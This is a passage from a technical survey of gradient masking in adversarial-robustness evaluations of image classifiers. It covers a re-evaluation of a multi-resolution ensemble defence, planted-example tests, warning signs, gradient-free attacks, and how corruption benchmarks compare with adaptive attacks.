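The other argument for the defence was visual. Fort and Lakshminarayanan started from a plain grey image and followed the gradient for 400 steps towards each of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100. The results looked like the target classes, whereas an ordinary network produced noise and a leading adversarially trained network produced only suggestive patterns. When they started from photographs and allowed large changes, the attack divided a pear into two apples and turned a cloud into a snowy mountain. They proposed that a model whose adversarial examples usually make sense to people will also be robust.

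Earlier work gave this idea some support. In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) describe recognisable gradients in adversarially trained networks and show that they also occur under randomised smoothing. Robust classifiers therefore tend to have recognisable gradients, but the argument for the defence needs the reverse, that classifiers with recognisable gradients tend to be robust. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) tested this in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* by training networks directly for recognisable gradients, and the networks became significantly more robust.

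Even so, recognisable gradients may not show that the defence is robust. In another experiment, Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a text, with a description of the University of Cambridge as the target. Changing the pixels directly produced noise. When they added random noise and shifts during the search and combined changes at many resolutions, the result was a recognisable picture of Cambridge. CLIP was the same in both cases, so the recognisable picture came from the search method. Their defence builds the same three ingredients into the classifier, which could make its gradients recognisable too.

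### The re-evaluation

Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, traced the masking to the defence's randomness and the way it combines predictions. In the final version of their paper (February 2025), they attacked 100 test images each from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at 8/255. Robust accuracy fell from 61.8% to 10.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 47.9% to 13.6% on CIFAR-100.

They built the attack in stages from standard adaptive techniques. In general, such an attack has to correct for the combining rule (CrossMax), the randomness and a search that stops too early. BPDA can replace CrossMax with a smoother rule, EOT can handle the randomness, and more steps or repeated attempts help when a single search gets stuck.

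The remaining 11% and 14% were each measured on 100 images, so the difference between the datasets is within sampling error. What remains may be real robustness, or a better attack may remove it. Either way, the defence is far weaker than adversarial training, which gives 44% or more on CIFAR-10. It also shows that recognisable gradients do not guarantee robustness.

### Plotting the loss surface

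Zhang and colleagues also used two checks that can reveal masking without a successful attack. One is to plot the loss around an image. An evaluator picks two directions u and v, for example the gradient and a random direction, and computes

L(x + s·u + t·v, y)

for a grid of values of s and t. If the surface slopes smoothly, following the gradient should lead somewhere useful. If it is full of spikes and pits, the gradient at one point says little about the loss a short distance away, and PGD can easily get stuck. For this defence the surface was rough.

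Such a plot takes only a few thousand runs of the network per image. Repeating it with fixed random draws would show how much of the roughness comes from randomness and how much from the rest of the defence. But a plot covers only two directions out of 3,072, and people may disagree about how rough it looks. It also doesn't show whether adversarial examples exist within the limit.

### Planting adversarial examples

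The other check is a test of the attack. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, modify a defence so that every image is certain to have an adversarial example, then run the original attack to see whether it finds one. For a network whose last layer is linear, the procedure for each clean image is:

1. Draw random points well inside the attacker's limit ε, and others exactly at distance ε.
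2. Run all the points through every layer of the network except the last.
3. Train a new linear last layer to put the inner points, including the clean image, in one class and the outer points in the other. Skip the image if no layer separates them perfectly.
4. Attack the new two-class network, starting from the clean image.

Every outer point is now an adversarial example within the limit, so a sufficiently strong attack should succeed on nearly every image. Zimmermann and colleagues require a success rate of at least 95%. They also try random guessing with about the same number of queries, because a test that random guessing passes is too easy. If the test is too hard, even an attack that breaks the real defence may fail it. They recommend starting with a hard test and making it easier until the attack succeeds, then comparing the attack with random guessing.

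Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defences whose original evaluations had all overstated robustness, and the test flagged eleven. For one defence, the original attack found a planted example for only 4% of images because the attack code had left part of the network in training mode, which changed its behaviour. After they fixed this and increased the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the attack passed the test with a perfect score, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%. Another defence tried to detect and reject adversarial images, but its evaluation had attacked only the classifier. Attacking both the classifier and the detector reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

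The two flawed evaluations that the test missed had different problems. In one, the attack worked but received the network's predicted label instead of the correct one, so it sometimes corrected the network's mistakes. The test can't detect this, because the modified network always classifies the clean image correctly. In the other, random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time, and Zimmermann and colleagues could not make the test harder. Four of the improved attacks also failed the test even though they broke the defences they targeted. An attack that fails the test is therefore a poor basis for claiming robustness, but it can still find many errors.

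On Fort and Lakshminarayanan's defence, the original evaluation passed this check only 60% of the time, far below the 95% threshold, so a robust accuracy of 62% or 48% from that attack is not good evidence of robustness. Unlike the noise test, this check works just as well on a defence trained on noise, because it measures whether the attack can find errors. However, unusual designs require changes to the check. For an earlier defence that combined several linear outputs, Zimmermann and colleagues trained a new two-class version of each output.

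### An error in the first attack

The first version of Zhang and colleagues' paper, from November 2024, wrongly reported near-zero robust accuracy. Fort (2025) explains in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that the attack ran for up to 20 rounds and, in each round, measured the 8/255 limit from the previous round's output instead of the original image. When Fort repeated the procedure, the largest change was 8/255 after one round, 15.8/255 after two, 23.6/255 after three and about 30.5/255 after four. One image from the attack had changed by 83/255, more than ten times the limit, and 20 rounds could in principle reach 160/255.

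Fort found the error in December 2024 by writing a separate version of the attack that tracked the size of the changes and then reading the original code. Zhang confirmed it the same month, and Florian Tramèr, the paper's senior author, publicly called it "an unfortunate mistake".

Robust accuracy is an upper limit on true robustness only if the attack obeys the threat model. An attack that breaks the rules can make a defence look worse than it is. The planted-example test wouldn't catch this error either, unless the evaluator also measured the distance, since an attack with too large a budget will find planted examples easily. The remedy is to compare every final image with its original and confirm that

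largest |x′ − x| over all pixel values ≤ 8/255

before counting it as a success. This takes one line of code.

Correcting the error raised the defence's robust accuracy, but not to the level originally claimed. Under Fort's own attack, which stayed within the limit, accuracy on CIFAR-100 was more than 20%. This figure is preliminary and comes from a stronger model than the one Zhang and colleagues attacked, one that uses all 54 layers of the network. It is still well below the 48% that Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported for their best CIFAR-100 model without adversarial training.

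Fort also argues that some successful attacks within the limit shouldn't count as errors, because they change what people see. At a lecture, Fort showed two attacked images and a short list of classes. Most of the audience agreed with the model that a house was a road and a sea was a mountain. If this happens often, robust accuracy at 8/255 understates how often a model agrees with people. But two images and a short list of answers can't show how often it happens, and small, blurry CIFAR images are easy to confuse anyway.

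### Corruption results

There seem to be no published results for this defence on CIFAR-10-C or CIFAR-100-C. Fort and Lakshminarayanan report none, although their training resembles parts of those benchmarks.

The defence probably improves accuracy on noisy images, because the network trained on Gaussian noise with a σ of 0.1 or 0.2 (the paper gives both values) and the noise in CIFAR-10-C goes up to about 0.1. The low-resolution copies should also help. If each pixel of the 8 × 8 copy is the average of 16 original pixels, averaging reduces the noise already in the image to a quarter of its strength. Training on contrast and colour changes may help on some of the other corruptions, though the defence's lower clean accuracy would work against this. If the gain is real, the defence is another false pass, but it can't count as one yet because nobody has measured the gain.

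The closest thing to a corruption test of this defence is in a master's thesis. *Rethinking Adversarial Examples* (Jabary, 2025) tested it on CIFAR-10 with gradient attacks and with semi-transparent patterns of repeated shapes, like those in some CAPTCHA puzzles. The patterns don't use gradients, but Jabary narrowed down 96 candidates by how much they reduced the ensemble's accuracy, so they are partly an attack. The combined layers did better than the last layer alone in all the harder experiments. Both belong to the same defended network, however, so this comparison can't replace a noise test that compares the defended network with an undefended one. Jabary concluded that the design shows promise but can't provide "zero-cost robustness" without adversarial training.

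## Checks for masking within adversarial evaluation

Researchers can also look for masking within the attacker's threat model by comparing the results of different attacks, running attacks that need no gradients, or measuring the gradients directly. Unlike corruption benchmarks, most of these checks use the same small input changes that the robustness claim covers. But each check misses some kinds of masking.

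### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that should not occur when a gradient attack works properly. In a black-box attack, the attacker can't see inside the network and must rely on its outputs or on images made to fool a different network.

| Warning sign | Why it should not happen |
|---|---|
| One-step attacks beat iterative ones | An iterative attack can take the same first step and then improve on it. If it does worse, it has probably got stuck. |
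| Black-box attacks beat white-box ones | A white-box attacker has all the information of a black-box attacker and more. |
| An attack without a limit fails on some images | The attacker could replace the whole image. |
| Random search finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss | Following a useful gradient is far more efficient than guessing. |
| Raising the limit doesn't raise the success rate | Every change allowed under the smaller limit is also allowed under the larger one. |

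Thermometer encoding showed the second sign, a black-box attack that succeeds more often than a white-box attack, in its original evaluation. Combined with adversarial training, it kept 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a white-box attack with perturbations of up to 0.031, but only 67% on images made to fool a different network. Athalye and colleagues later used BPDA to reduce its accuracy to 30%, below the 47% that adversarial training achieved alone.

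*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes a case of the third sign. The inventors of a defence made of several separately trained classifiers had reported nearly 40% accuracy at an ℓ∞ bound of 0.5. With pixel values from 0 to 1, that bound lets an attacker turn every image into the same flat grey. The classifier must give these identical images the same label, so with ten equally common classes it could get at most 10% right. The inventors instead argued that the rapid fall in accuracy at larger bounds was evidence against masking. An extra logarithm in the loss made the gradients numerically unstable, which probably caused the inflated accuracy.

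Checking for these signs takes little extra computation, since most evaluations already include one-step and iterative attacks, and raising the limit only requires rerunning the same attack. A sign shows that the attack missed adversarial examples, but not how many. It can appear only if someone runs the attacks being compared. The original evaluation of stochastic activation pruning used only a single-step attack, so it had no iterative result for comparison.

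A network can also mask its gradients from single-step attacks without showing the first sign. In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, a CIFAR-10 network trained with the fast gradient sign method at 16/255 kept 77% accuracy against a single-step attack at 8/255, above its clean accuracy of 71%. PGD, an iterative attack, was stronger, as it should be, and reduced accuracy to 0%. The paper therefore treats a large gap between single-step and stronger attacks as another warning sign.

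### A defence that reportedly shows none of the signs

Athalye and colleagues warned that their list might not cover every case of masking, but other researchers began to use it as a checklist that could clear a defence. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) provides a counterexample.

They examined parametric noise injection, which adds fresh Gaussian noise to a network's weights or to the outputs of its layers every time it runs. If v is one of these values, the network uses

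v + α · η

where η is the noise and training adjusts its strength α. The defence's inventors had reported none of the five signs, and Popovic and colleagues relied on that report without repeating the tests. They trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes, using adversarial training both with and without the injected noise. Then they attacked each network with ten steps of PGD from five starting points. For the noisy networks they repeated the attack with EOT, averaging 25 gradients at every step. These are some of the results at 4/255:

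| Injected noise | Clean accuracy | One-step attack | PGD | PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1% | 61.7% | 50.9% | Not needed |
| In the weights, one strength per layer | 82.0% | 71.2% | 60.6% | 44.5% |
| In the weights, one strength per weight | 79.8% | 72.4% | 63.4% | 48.0% |
| In the layer outputs, one strength per layer | 82.1% | 67.3% | 55.1% | 42.6% |

Across the five versions tested, the noise appeared to add 4 to 12 points of robust accuracy under ordinary PGD. With EOT, the noise turned out to lower robust accuracy by 3 to 8 points. The pattern was the same on a vision transformer with all 1,000 classes, but the differences were smaller.

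PGD beat the one-step attack on every version, so the first sign was absent. A gradient from a single noisy run is worse than an average of 25, but it still points roughly the right way, so PGD can still do better than cruder attacks. All five signs depend on a simpler attack doing unexpectedly well or on PGD failing badly at large limits, so they can easily miss an attack that works moderately well but could work much better. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding EOT to the checklist, which here takes 25 times the gradient computation, but caution that even this may not catch every case.

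### Random search compared with random noise

The fourth warning sign and the noise test both rely on random changes, but the sizes of those changes differ greatly. To check for the warning sign, Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the attacker's limit.

For an image classifier, that is almost hopeless. Take the linear classifier whose nearest error is 0.23 away in 3,072 dimensions, and try random points at an ℓ2 distance of 1. The part of such a change that points straight at the boundary has a standard deviation of

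1 / √3,072 ≈ 0.018

so the boundary is 0.23/0.018, or about 13, standard deviations away. The chance that a random point crosses it is less than one in 10³⁷. A distance of 1 is realistic, too, because random changes of up to 8/255 in every pixel value have almost exactly that length. Yet if the classifier spreads its weights evenly, an attacker can cross the boundary by changing each value by only 1.07/255.

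The boundary would have to be within about 0.08 for 100,000 random points to have a reasonable chance of including an error. Random search therefore detects masking only when errors are extremely close or fill an unusually large share of the permitted region, so finding no errors is hardly evidence of robustness.

Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 crosses the same boundary 1% of the time, but it changes about three-quarters of the pixel values by more than 8/255. An error on such a noisy image is not an adversarial example under the threat model and only suggests that one may be nearby, whereas an error found by random search within the limit proves that one exists. The noise test needs far less computing, since it can run the network once on each of 10,000 test images, while a random search of the suggested size runs it 100,000 times on a single image.

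### Attacks that need no gradients

Gradient-free attacks make better use of their guesses. One of them, the Boundary Attack, exposed the ℓ2 weakness of the adversarially trained digit classifier. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger, 2021) used the same attack on digit classifiers trained with differential privacy, which limits how much a network can reveal about any one training image by clipping each image's influence and adding noise during training. Earlier researchers had reported that some differentially private networks also resisted attacks.

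For some private networks, PGD stopped improving after about ten steps and never fooled the network on every image. Boenisch and colleagues then ran the Boundary Attack for 25,000 steps per image, compared with 40 for PGD. At an ℓ2 distance of 1, the Boundary Attack succeeded on 19.1% of images for an ordinary network, and on 98.3% and 93.6% for the two private networks where PGD had stalled.

They also deliberately produced masking through their choice of training settings. For one such network, a gradient-based attack that looks for small ℓ2 changes needed a distance of 1.82 to succeed on every image, compared with 1.20 for an ordinary network. The masked network therefore seemed about 50% more robust, but the Boundary Attack succeeded on 82.7% of images at a distance of only 1. The third warning sign was missing because the gradient-based attack did eventually succeed on every image, though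 for several images it did so by turning the digit completely black.

Some gradient-free attacks inherit the weaknesses of gradients. SPSA still follows an estimated slope, which helps if the computed gradient is wrong or zero, but not if the loss really does slope in a misleading direction. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* compares PGD, SPSA and AutoAttack at 8/255 on two published CIFAR-10 defences:

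| Defence | PGD, 8/255 | PGD, 16/255 | SPSA, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Scatter | 67.5% | 61.5% | 67.0% | 39.0% |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 73.5% | 70.0% | 73.0% | 39.0% |

SPSA and PGD gave almost identical results, and both overstated robustness by about 30 points. The fifth warning sign was more useful here. Doubling the limit lowered accuracy under PGD by only 6 and 3.5 points, but by 26 to 34 points for the nine other published defences in the comparison.

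AutoAttack did much better because it combines several kinds of search. Comparing its component attacks can also reveal masking, which is likely if Square Attack fools the network on images where the gradient attacks failed. The public code warns users about some conditions that make the result unreliable, such as random outputs or zero gradients. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) puts a full run at about 360 seconds of GPU time per model. AutoAttack can still miss many adversarial examples, as it did with DiffPure.

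### Zero gradients in ballot classifiers

The ballot classifiers show that masking can arise from ordinary training and that a small change to the attack can remove it. Mahmood and colleagues took 1,000 images of bubbles, half marked and half blank, that each network classified correctly. For a ResNet-20 trained on clearly filled and empty bubbles, the gradient was exactly zero at the first step of PGD on all 1,000 images. For a smaller convolutional network, it was zero on all 500 marked bubbles but on none of the blank ones. A linear classifier had no zero gradients.

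They traced the zeros to the step that turns logits into probabilities. For one marked image, the ResNet-20's logits were 49.2 for "mark" and −48.6 for "blank". The probability of "blank" is therefore

e^(−48.6) / (e^(49.2) + e^(−48.6)) ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁴³

Standard 32-bit arithmetic keeps full precision only down to about 10⁻³⁸, and the computer rounded this probability to 0 and the other to 1. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits is the vector of probabilities minus the correct answer:

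(1, 0) − (1, 0) = (0, 0)

The gradients in all the earlier layers are multiples of this one, so they were zero as well. A similar image had logits of 18.5 and −18.1, which gave "blank" a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶. The computer could store that number, so the gradient was not zero. PGD uses only the sign of each gradient value, so a tiny gradient works as well as a large one and only an exact zero stops it. Starting from a random point does not always fix this, because the gradient can still be zero at later steps.

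Mahmood and colleagues replaced the loss with a simple difference of logits:

L = z(wrong class) − z(correct class)

They adapted it from one of AutoAttack's losses, which divides a similar difference by a quantity that needs at least three classes. The gradient of the new loss with respect to the two logits is always +1 and −1, however confident the network is. They tested both losses with AutoAttack's version of PGD. The table gives the ResNet-20's accuracy at different limits, where 255/255 allows any change at all:

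| Training images | Loss used by the attack | 4/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear bubbles only | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Clear bubbles only | Difference of logits | 100% | 99.5% | 50.0% | 0% |
| Clear bubbles and ambiguous marks | Cross-entropy | 16.8% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| Clear bubbles and ambiguous marks | Difference of logits | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

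The cross-entropy results contain two warning signs of gradient masking. An unlimited attack failed on many images, and the accuracy of the network trained on ambiguous marks rose as the attack's limit grew. The linear classifier and one of the transformers had no such problem, and the two losses gave almost identical results on them.

Masking did not always hide a weakness, though. The network trained on clear bubbles kept 99.5% accuracy at 16/255 even after the new loss had restored the attack, so it seems to have been robust to changes of that size despite its useless gradients.

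Counting zero gradients takes one gradient computation per image and would have caught this problem, though it doesn't detect misleading gradients that are nonzero. The noise test would have been hard to apply because these networks had no defence to test. Privately trained digit classifiers were an earlier example of networks with masked gradients but no defence.

### Numerical measures of masking

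Several researchers have tried to replace the warning signs with a number. CLEVER, a score from 2018, estimates how far an image is from its nearest error. Suppose the correct class leads by a margin m and the margin can shrink by at most K per unit of distance. Then there is no error closer than

m / K

CLEVER estimates K by computing gradients at random points around the image. Goodfellow pointed out that putting the staircase function in front of a network makes almost all of these gradients zero. CLEVER then estimates K as zero and, as the noise test would not, rates the network as extremely robust even though the network's decisions have hardly changed.

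One objection is that CLEVER applies only to functions without sudden jumps. Goodfellow answered by replacing each jump with a steep ramp, narrow enough that the random points almost never land on it. Rounding also makes every function on a digital computer change in steps, so no real network strictly meets the condition. When CLEVER fails, its user sees a good score and no warning.

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* tests five other measures and recommends two. One compares the direction of a single-step attack with that of a ten-step PGD attack. The other compares the total change to the input after each PGD step with the total after the next. Both use cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and about 0 for unrelated ones. On the first measure, the nine published defences without clear signs of masking scored between 0.65 and 0.77, while Feature Scatter scored 0.48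 and Adversarial Interpolation 0.45. A network with catastrophic overfitting scored 0.07.

These measures need far less computation than AutoAttack, and they flagged two defences that SPSA had missed. But two fully trained networks without a defence also scored below 0.08, although PGD fooled them on every image. A low score means that the loss surface is irregular, which doesn't always stop an attack. Scores also depend on the network's architecture, so an evaluator needs a robust network of the same design for comparison.

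*AUTO-ART* uses a simpler signal and flags a network if the average length of its loss gradients is above 0.1. This flagged two of ten leaderboard models. One was a fast adversarial training model from 2020 that had shown no sign of masking in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, with a normal direction score of 0.69. The rule would also miss the ballot classifiers, because their gradients were too small. Talluri combines gradient length with two other signals, including the gap between white-box and black-box attacks, which makes more sense than using it alone.

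### Attack trajectories and canaries

*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) casts further doubt on using gradient directions alone. Durgule recorded every step of 20-step PGD attacks on small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothes, using 3,000 images per network. Two of the networks had adversarial training, one at a limit of 0.1 and the other at 0.2.

| Network | Accuracy under PGD at 0.1 | Accuracy under PGD at 0.2 | Similarity of gradients at the first step |
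|---|---|---|---|
| Trained at 0.1 | 73.0% | 8.4% | 0.758 |
| Trained at 0.2 | 75.3% | 68.2% | 0.198 |

The network that was more robust at 0.2 had much less consistent gradients. Durgule concludes that robustness does not require consistent gradients. This may be right, but the study used only one attack, PGD. The inconsistent gradients could also mean that the more robust network was masking its gradients. A gradient-free attack would help distinguish the two explanations.

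Durgule also found that the loss rose by similar amounts in both networks during the attack, and took this as evidence that loss curves don't indicate robustness. However, the recorded attacks used a limit of 0.1, at which the networks were almost equally robust, so similar curves should be expected. The number of steps before the network made an error separated the robust networks from the ordinary one more clearly. Recording it takes almost no extra work, but it measures PGD's success, so masking would inflate it too.

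In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) change the training data instead. They create "canaries" by giving 1% or 5% of the training images a wrong label, usually the one that another network ranks as second most likely. After training, they run 20 steps of PGD on each canary whose wrong label the network has learned, looking for a small change to the image that makes the network predict the right label.

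| Training on CIFAR-10 with 1% canaries | Success of an ordinary attack at 8/255 | Canaries restored at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 36.8% | 91.1% |
| MART | 35.5% | 88.6% |
| TRADES | 38.7% | 64.3% |

The three methods had similar robust accuracy, between 50% and 53%, but TRADES differed from the other two in the audit. With standard adversarial training, a change of 4/255 restored 61% of the canaries. Jung and Szyller also audited randomised smoothing. The average proved radius was 0.45 for ordinary images and 0.06 for canaries, and no attack succeeded within a proved radius.

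These figures describe unusually fragile images with deliberately wrong labels, so they are a poor guide to how often attacks on ordinary images succeed. The audit also depends on PGD, which is a problem when checking for masking. A masked network might do well because PGD can't restore the canaries. However, a very low success rate on images chosen for their closeness to the boundary would itself be suspicious. The main experiments include no masked defence, so it is unclear how the audit would turn out for one. Unlike the planted-example test, the audit also requires retraining the whole network.

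### Which test has caught masking first

There seems to be no published case in which a corruption test exposed a defence's masking before an adversarial attack did. The clearest cases of masking compare as follows:

| Case | What first exposed the masking | Result on noisy or corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing defences on ImageNet | Adaptive attacks, 2018 | No gain, published in 2019 |
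| Digit classifier under ℓ2 attacks | Gradient-free attack, 2018 | Loss in noise, published in 2019 |
| Privately trained digit classifiers | Gradient-free attack, 2021 | None known |
| Parametric noise injection | PGD with EOT, 2022 | None known |
| ADP, standard version | PGD with full gradients, 2023 | Gain, published in 2021 |
| "Ensemble everything everywhere" | Adaptive attack, 2024 | None known |
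| Ballot classifiers | Zero gradients and a changed loss, 2025 | None known |

Ford and colleagues chose the preprocessing defences because others had already broken them, so their experiment could not have come before the successful attacks. For ADP, the corruption scores came before the decisive attack, but they were misleading.

The warning signs have a better record. Thermometer encoding's inventors published the 67% and 80% figures themselves, and the warning sign for the defence with nearly 40% accuracy at a limit of 0.5 was also published before anyone broke it. In both cases the inventors missed or misread the evidence. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) points out that the loss plot and the planted-example test could have given a similar warning about "Ensemble everything everywhere".

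Corruption tests may not have had similar success partly because few people have tried using them this way. Researchers who propose a defence rarely compare it with an undefended network under noise. When Vaishnavi and colleagues did report corruption scores for AAA, they used the improvement as evidence that the defence worked.

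## How to combine corruption tests with attacks

Fifteen of the models and defences discussed so far have results on both kinds of test. The table gives each one's change in accuracy relative to an undefended network, in percentage points. The corruption results are for noisy images where a separate noise score exists and for the full corruption suite otherwise.

| Case | Adversarial robustness | Corruption result | Standard attack | Strongest attack or proof | Verdict of corruption test |
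|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six preprocessing defences, ImageNet | Failed | No gain in noise | Up to 98% | 0% or bypassed | Correct (six times) |
| Adversarial training, CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | Genuine | +19, noise | 47% | 44% | Correct |
| Adversarial training, CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | Genuine | +29, noise | 67% | Not reported | Correct |
| Adversarial training, MNIST | Genuine | −19, noise | 89% | 88% | False alarm |
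| Certified network, MNIST | Genuine | −6, all corruptions | Not needed | Proved | False alarm |
| Adversarial training, ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Probably genuine at a tiny limit | −9, noise | 59% | Not reported | False alarm |
| AugMix and DeepAugment, CIFAR-10 | Almost none | +34, noise | 3% | Not needed | False pass |
| Training on ten perturbations, ImageNet classes | Almost none | +15, noise | 1% | Not needed | False pass |
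| ADP, CIFAR-10 | Overstated | +42, noise | 67% | 33% | False pass |
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10 | Overstated | +6, all corruptions | 64% | 47% | False pass |

(For the network trained on ten perturbations, the figure is the change in the share of clean accuracy that it keeps.)

The corruption test gave eight correct verdicts, three false alarms and four false passes. The six preprocessing defences come from one experiment on similar designs. If they count as a single case, only three of ten verdicts are correct. The test cast doubt on six of the ten models without the robustness in question and on three of the five genuine defences. That is 60% of each group, so in this sample a missing gain is not evidence for or against that robustness.

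The result depends more on the dataset than on robustness. All five CIFAR-10 models gained accuracy, both MNIST models lost accuracy, and seven of the eight ImageNet models showed no gain. An evaluator therefore needs to know how a genuine defence performs on the same images before interpreting a new defence's score.

These proportions are not error rates, because the sample wasn't random. The six preprocessing defences were known failures, the MNIST model is a well-known exception, and two of the false passes were never proposed as adversarial defences. A fair estimate would require something like testing every defence from one conference on noisy inputs before anyone attacked it.

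### An order for the evaluation

The evaluator can run the tests that need the least computation first, then write down what to expect from the attacks before seeing the attack results.

1. Fix the threat model, including the limit, the distance measure and, for a random defence, how many attempts the attacker gets. This step decides how much weight the noise test deserves. It deserves most for an ℓ2 claim and less for an ℓ∞ claim, since a network can gain ℓ∞ robustness by relying on fewer pixels.
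2. Plot accuracy against σ, starting from zero, for three models: the defended one, an undefended one and an adversarially trained one, all with the same architecture and training data. If the adversarially trained model gains and the defence does not, the defence becomes suspect. If neither gains, the test is uninformative on this dataset and the suspicion lapses.
3. Report the other corruptions by category. This can rescue a defence with a poor average, such as the CIFAR-10 network that gained 25 points in noise but lost a point overall because of fog and low contrast. It can't confirm that a defence works, because ADP has the same strengths and weaknesses as adversarial training.
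4. Run the masking checks: the five warning signs, a count of zero gradients and the planted-example test. These change how far to trust the attack results that follow. A failed check means that a high robust accuracy counts for little until someone improves the attack.
5. Run AutoAttack, and confirm that every altered image is within the limit. A low robust accuracy settles the matter, whatever the noise test showed. A high one is provisional.
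6. Run adaptive attacks on the complete defence. These can confirm or overturn a high score from AutoAttack.

The second step needs noise strong enough to cause errors. For an ℓ2 claim, σ should be at least half the claimed distance. The half-space formula predicts that a linear classifier's error rate is 2.3% when σ is half that distance, but less than one in a million when σ is a fifth of it. Very strong noise, however, may stop people from recognising the object.

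### Four combinations of results

The first five steps show whether a defence's gain in noise is high or low compared with the adversarially trained model's, and whether its robust accuracy is high or low.

| Gain in noise | Robust accuracy | Cases with this pattern | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Adversarial training on CIFAR-10; ADP and DiffPure before stronger attacks | Find out whether the defence trained on noise or removes it, then attack with full gradients and EOT |
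| Low | High | Preprocessing defences before adaptive attacks; adversarial training on MNIST | Gradient-free attacks, BPDA and EOT; then the same attacks under an ℓ2 limit |
| High | Low | AugMix and DeepAugment; training on noise | Check that the attack obeyed the limit, then measure robustness at smaller limits |
| Low | Low | An ordinary network | None, unless the developer suspects a bug in the defence |

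A low gain with high robust accuracy is the pattern that Ford and colleagues had in mind, and it justifies the most effort on adaptive attacks. The pattern can also occur without gradient masking. If the defence survives those attacks under its ℓ∞ limit but fails under an ℓ2 limit, it may work like the MNIST model, which ignores small changes to each pixel but reacts strongly to large ones.

If a defence has high robust accuracy and high accuracy under noise, but it removes noise or was trained on it, the evaluator should disregard the noise result when judging the robust accuracy.

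A network with a high gain but low robust accuracy doesn't need to be checked for masking, because the attack has already found its adversarial examples. It may still be useful where noise is the only concern, or for randomised smoothing.

### A hypothetical defence

All the numbers in this example are invented. A new CIFAR-10 defence randomly shifts and rounds each image before classifying it. Its inventors report 62% robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, using 20 steps of PGD. An evaluator measures the following, with 10,000 images for each noise level:

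| Test | Undefended | New defence | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 95% | 90% | 87% |
| Noise, σ = 0.05 | 70% | 68% | 84% |
| Noise, σ = 0.1 | 35% | 37% | 75% |
| PGD, 8/255 | 0% | 62% | 47% |
| AutoAttack, 8/255 | 0% | 41% | 44% |

At σ = 0.1 the defence gains two points. The standard error of that difference is about 0.7 points, so the gain is probably real, but adversarial training gains 40 points. The defence has made up

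(37 − 35) / (75 − 35) = 5%

of the difference between the undefended and adversarially trained models, although its reported robust accuracy is 15 points above the adversarially trained model's. That mismatch is the reason for suspicion.

The masking checks strengthen the suspicion of gradient masking. A single-step attack leaves 57% accuracy, compared with 62% for PGD, and the original attack finds only 40% of planted adversarial examples. AutoAttack then reduces accuracy to 41%. The noise result is a reason to continue, although someone who had run only AutoAttack might stop here and conclude that the defence is nearly as good as adversarial training, with better clean accuracy. The evaluator uses BPDA for the rounding step, averages gradients over 50 random shifts, and reduces accuracy to 6%.

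In this example, the noise test led the evaluator to keep attacking a defence with a plausible score, though it didn't prove anything. If the inventors had also included a Gaussian denoiser, accuracy at σ = 0.1 might have been 80%, and the evaluator might have stopped at 41% and wrongly passed the defence. If accuracy under the adaptive attack had been 40% instead of 6%, the low noise score would probably have been a false alarm.

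### JPEG files and other measurement errors

File compression can erase a real gain. On the most severe Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C, the noise-trained network of Ford and colleagues scored 57% when they added the noise in memory but only 10% on the released JPEG files, although the two versions of an image are hard to tell apart by eye.

JPEG compression can also reverse which model scores higher. At the mildest contrast setting, the noise-trained network was about 1.7 points less accurate than the ordinary one on images corrupted in memory, but about 1.4 points more accurate on the JPEG files. In the heaviest fog, compression shrank its deficit from 11 points to less than 3. An evaluator should therefore corrupt the images in memory, with the same random numbers for every model, or save them without loss. CIFAR-10-C doesn't have this problem because its files are uncompressed arrays. Comparisons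 with published ImageNet-C scores still require using the JPEG files for every model.

Differences in clean accuracy are harder to remove. *VanillaBench* reports that robust models on the RobustBench leaderboard have lower clean accuracy than ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture, by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. Comparing absolute accuracy in noise penalises the defence for this loss. Comparing the share of clean accuracy that each model keeps can instead favour a model whose clean accuracy was poor. In *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026), for example, a model called ABMIL kept 96% of its clean performance on corrupted medical images and ZACH-ViT kept 92%, but ZACH-ViT still ranked first on those images.

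Correcting for clean accuracy with a fitted line works poorly for noise. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier results for ordinary CIFAR-10 networks in which clean accuracy explained none of the variation in accuracy under Gaussian noise. Among adversarially trained networks, it explained 84%. The noise test compares these two groups, and the same correction can't serve both. A simpler remedy is to include σ = 0 in the plot and repeat the comparison on only those images that all three models classify correctly without noise.

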